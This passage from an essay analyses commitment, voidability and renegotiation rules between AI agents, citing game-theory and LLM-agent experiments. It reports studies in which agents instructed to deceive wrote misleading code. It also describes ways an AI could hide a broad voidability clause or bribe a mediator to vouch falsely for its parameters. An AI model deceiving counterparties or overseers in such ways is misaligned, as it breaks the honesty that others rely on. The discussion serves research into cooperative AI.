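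The design also suits agents that haven't finished thinking. An agent can bid for a contract on a rough estimate, calculate more carefully if it wins, and leave if the contract no longer looks worthwhile. Counterparties would normally avoid an agent that could leave a deal because it had turned out badly, but here the penalty compensates them. Sandholm and Lesser show that such contracts can raise the expected payoff of both sides, and can make deals possible that neither side would accept if it had to commit fully.

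A penalty gives each side a reason to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose A would gain 10 by escaping a contract, and whichever side leaves must pay the other 4. If A leaves, it keeps 6. If A waits and B leaves, A is free and collects the penalty, for a total of 14. If B stays, A remains bound and gains nothing. Assuming A has to decide before B does, it should wait if it thinks B is more than about 43% likely to leave. Both AIs may then stay in a contract that both want to end.

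A voidability rule with restitution would have the same problem whenever both AIs regretted a deal. They could reduce it by submitting sealed decisions at the same time, with no payment if both want to leave. In the example, A would then leave unless it thought B was more than 60% likely to leave.

### What readable code reveals

The other AI knows from the public rule that the first AI will void any commitment a clear-headed agent would have refused. But to know whether the rule covers its own deal, the other AI has to predict what the first AI will conclude after years of reflection. The first AI can't reliably predict this either, which is why it needs to reflect.

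Programs can sometimes settle such questions by proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots interact, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that they can find the proof, so they cooperate.

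A FairBot facing an AI with a voidability clause would need to prove that the AI's reflection will never satisfy the trigger. It would almost certainly fail and defect, even if the chance of voiding were 1%. However carefully the AI drafts the clause, it can therefore deal only with counterparties that accept a probability instead of a proof. Better proof methods can't remove the difficulty entirely, because Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding how arbitrary programs will behave.

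Most of a modern AI isn't written as readable rules. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network stores its strategy in a huge number of parameters that other agents can't interpret. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models can interpret approximately. An AI could write much of a voidability rule this way, including the dates, the scope and the formula for restitution. But the code for the trigger would still have to call the neural network that does the reflecting.

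The counterparty also needs to know that the AI runs the code it has shown. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn that if a mediator vouches for an agent's parameters, the agent can bribe the mediator to lie, and no single agent can prove that the mediator cheated. Cryptographic proofs could replace the mediator, but at the time they made models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. The alternative is to watch for cheating and punish it afterwards, which Sun and colleagues consider inadequate when a single act of cheating could occasionally bring an enormous gain.

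Even a perfect proof would cover only the parameters the AI has today. A later version of the AI, after more training, will decide whether to void the commitment, and nobody can inspect that version yet. A counterparty could ask for proof that the later version will still contain the restitution formula, but not for proof of what it will think.

A counterparty with enough computing power might copy the young AI's parameters and have the copy reflect early. The counterparty would then know before the AI itself did whether the AI would void a deal. This does little harm if the counterparty uses the forecast only to avoid deals that would fail, since those are mostly deals the AI would regret. But the counterparty could also reword a bad offer until the copy no longer objected. A young AI can safely publish its rule, but it should be much more careful about who gets its parameters.

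### When both are immature

The rule described so far protects a single young AI dealing with competent counterparties. If both parties are young, each may be unable to assess the promises it relies on, and its decision to rely on them is itself an early commitment.

Two AIs, A and B, are unlikely to mature at the same time. Suppose they have made 100 deals, of which 20 harm A and benefit B, and another 20 harm B and benefit A. If A matures first, it can void the 20 that harm it and keep the 20 that harm B. B stays bound by those until it matures, and if its developer never improves it, B may stay bound permanently. Restitution doesn't help, because A isn't voiding the deals that harm B.

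To prevent this, the rules could let both AIs start voiding commitments on the same day, once the slower one has matured. But A would then be bound by its bad deals for longer, and B might delay maturing to keep them in force. A deadline would limit the delay. Alternatively, the rules could require an AI that matures first to have an outside reviewer examine all its deals with the slower one, including those it wants to keep.

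Maturing can also leave both AIs worse off. Sandholm and Lesser give an example with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If the buttons for cooperating and defecting are unlabeled, the players press at random and get a combined 4.5 on average. With labels, both defect and their combined payoff is 2. Two young AIs might similarly cooperate because neither has noticed that it could gain by defecting, and stop once both notice. A trigger that counted this discovery as a sign of earlier incompetence would end an arrangement that a clear-headed agent would gladly have accepted.

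The two AIs' rules may also conflict. One might follow Wisconsin's approach to restitution and return only what it still has, while the other follows Tennessee's and pays for what it has used. Each would think its own rule was fair, as the two AIs did when they defined bullying differently. This disagreement is less dangerous than that one because it concerns the size of a refund, and AIs that can read each other's programs can find it before they make a deal. But each AI still has a reason to fix its own rule early and leave the other to adapt, so a small commitment race could develop over the restitution rules.

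### Counterparties the AI will never meet

Partners in acausal trade might be too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Each spends some resources on what the other values because it predicts the other will do the same. Whether such trade is possible in practice is speculative, but an immature AI might believe in it and make commitments based on that belief.

Most of a voidability rule has no use here. The AI can't announce the rule to a distant partner, return what it received, or tell the partner it has ratified the deal, and no reviewer can hear both sides. The partner can only predict the AI's policy, including when the AI will void a commitment. If the partner predicts well, the Prisoner's Dilemma figures without restitution still apply, and it should cooperate only if *v* is at most 2/3.

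The nearest substitute for restitution is partial performance. An AI that had committed 10 units of its resources to its partner's values could plan to spend 8 units on them even if it voided the commitment. This plan would make the AI a more attractive partner, but only to a partner that had already predicted the plan, and nobody could check that the AI had spent the 8 units.

A mature AI would find these commitments especially easy to drop, because nobody could complain or sue. But an updateless AI would void them only in the cases it had planned for, as if its partner were watching.

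The plan should let an AI void an acausal commitment if it later finds that it never had a good reason to believe in the partner. Such a commitment depends entirely on the AI's beliefs about somebody it has never encountered, and an immature AI's prior may include partners as fanciful as the lizards who reward ordinary updating. Voiding the commitment harms nobody if the partner doesn't exist, and if it does, it loses a trade that it could have had only because the AI was confused. A simpler precaution is for the AI to make no acausal commitments until it has matured, although an AI that believed it was in a commitment race might not be willing to wait.

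### Renegotiating instead of voiding

AIs that can read each other's code could also agree in advance to replace bad outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes programs that do this. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players act that is certain to leave none of them worse off. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it instead, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

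A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, called its default, and an extra routine. The routine checks whether the other program has a similar routine. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults. If both routines propose the same replacement for that outcome, both programs carry out the replacement. In every other case, the program plays its default.

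In one example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite slot, the two people don't meet. With renegotiation programs, the assistants can notice the clash and agree on slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by adding such a routine, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. Its demands stay as firm against anyone who would have given in, because the routine changes the outcome only when both sides would be at least as well off. But a right to void commitments weakens the agent's demands against everyone who knows about that right.

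The two sides might still disagree about which replacement to use. In a more elaborate version, each program lists the replacements it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed procedure picks from the overlap. Under further assumptions about each side's beliefs, both sides are willing to accept enough replacements that each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each side, the value of slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents don't always have a reason to accept more replacements than this guarantee requires, so they may get only the minimum.

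The guarantee can be worth very different amounts to the two sides. In the earlier example, two AIs divide 100 units and the second can use at most 50. An efficient division gives the first AI at least 50 units and the second AI the rest, so the first is guaranteed 50 units and the second none. Even getting nothing is far better for the second AI than a war that would leave it worse off than if the two had never met.

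Renegotiation may also encourage tougher demands, as voiding can. Suppose each assistant in the meeting example either insists on its own side's favourite slot or gives way, and they can't communicate first. Without renegotiation, in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each insists three quarters of the time and gets 0.75 on average. With renegotiation, each gets 1 from a clash instead of 0, so insisting carries no risk and both always insist. Each then gets 1, which is more than 0.75 but only half the average of 2 they would get by taking turns.

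Unlike voiding, renegotiation doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI was immature when it made a commitment. But it works only if both AIs run programs that allow it, and it can't fix a bargain that is efficient but unfair. Alice's commitment to accept any offer above 20% leads to a deal that wastes nothing, so any change that helped her would hurt Bob. A renegotiation program would therefore leave the deal unchanged, while a voidability rule could release her from the commitment.

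An AI could use its voiding right to add a renegotiation routine to an old commitment. Suppose an AI vowed to punish bullies before it had heard of such routines. After maturing, it could keep the vow but add that it will accept a replacement that leaves neither side worse off. This should be the least controversial use of a voidability rule, because it takes nothing from the other side and so raises no question of restitution.

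The theory assumes that programs can read each other precisely and recognize each other's routines. Some institutions already come close to this. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. They also suggest that countries could pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass suitable laws too.

### Experiments with AI agents

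Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand strategic code. They gave the models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies so a model couldn't simply recognize a famous one. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers also scrambled every other name in the code. The models had more trouble classifying programs that involved chance.

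An AI that misread one voidability clause in eight would make serious mistakes, though models released since the test can probably do better. The test was also much easier than predicting whether a clause will apply. It covered ten rounds against a known opponent. The researchers could find the right answer by running the program, but nobody can run ten years of an AI's reflection to check a forecast.

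Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten independent runs, the agents wrote programs ten times, and each could see its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

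The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead. But they didn't score much more than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to them. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, the pure score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established.

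An AI could write a voidability clause that looks narrow but applies constantly, so counterparties should test how the clause behaves as well as read it. They may also neglect to examine the clause. The agents' programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, relying instead on how opponents had behaved. Relying on past behaviour would fail with a voidability clause, because the clause does nothing until the AI matures.

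In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), the agents learned by trial and error whether to commit. In each step, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw the others' proposals and chose whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them committed, they had to carry out the plan. Otherwise, each could take any action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents trained with this method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when they didn't both commit. Agents that trained independently with no way to commit ended up defecting. In another game, no agreement about a single step could benefit both sides, because one agent had to lose 1 for the other to gain 2. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained a net 1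 every two steps.

Taking turns depends on the second agent returning the favour. Zhu and colleagues' environment enforced every joint commitment, so no agent could take its 2 and then void the rest. Their results show what AIs can gain from binding commitments, but not how much of that gain would remain if agents had a right to void them, or whether agents keep promises that nobody enforces.

A small change to the experiment would test the first question. The environment could release agents from their commitments at random, with a known probability *v*. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhu and colleagues used, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other loses nothing. If only one agent could be released, and it always defected when released, the other would lose 1 + 2*v* on average and should stop committing once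 *v* passed one half. If both could be released independently, each would lose 1 + *v* on average. That is less than the 2 each would lose from mutual defection unless *v* is 1, so both should keep committing. If the agents stopped committing at a much lower *v*, even a fair, reciprocal rule would reduce cooperation more than these calculations suggest.
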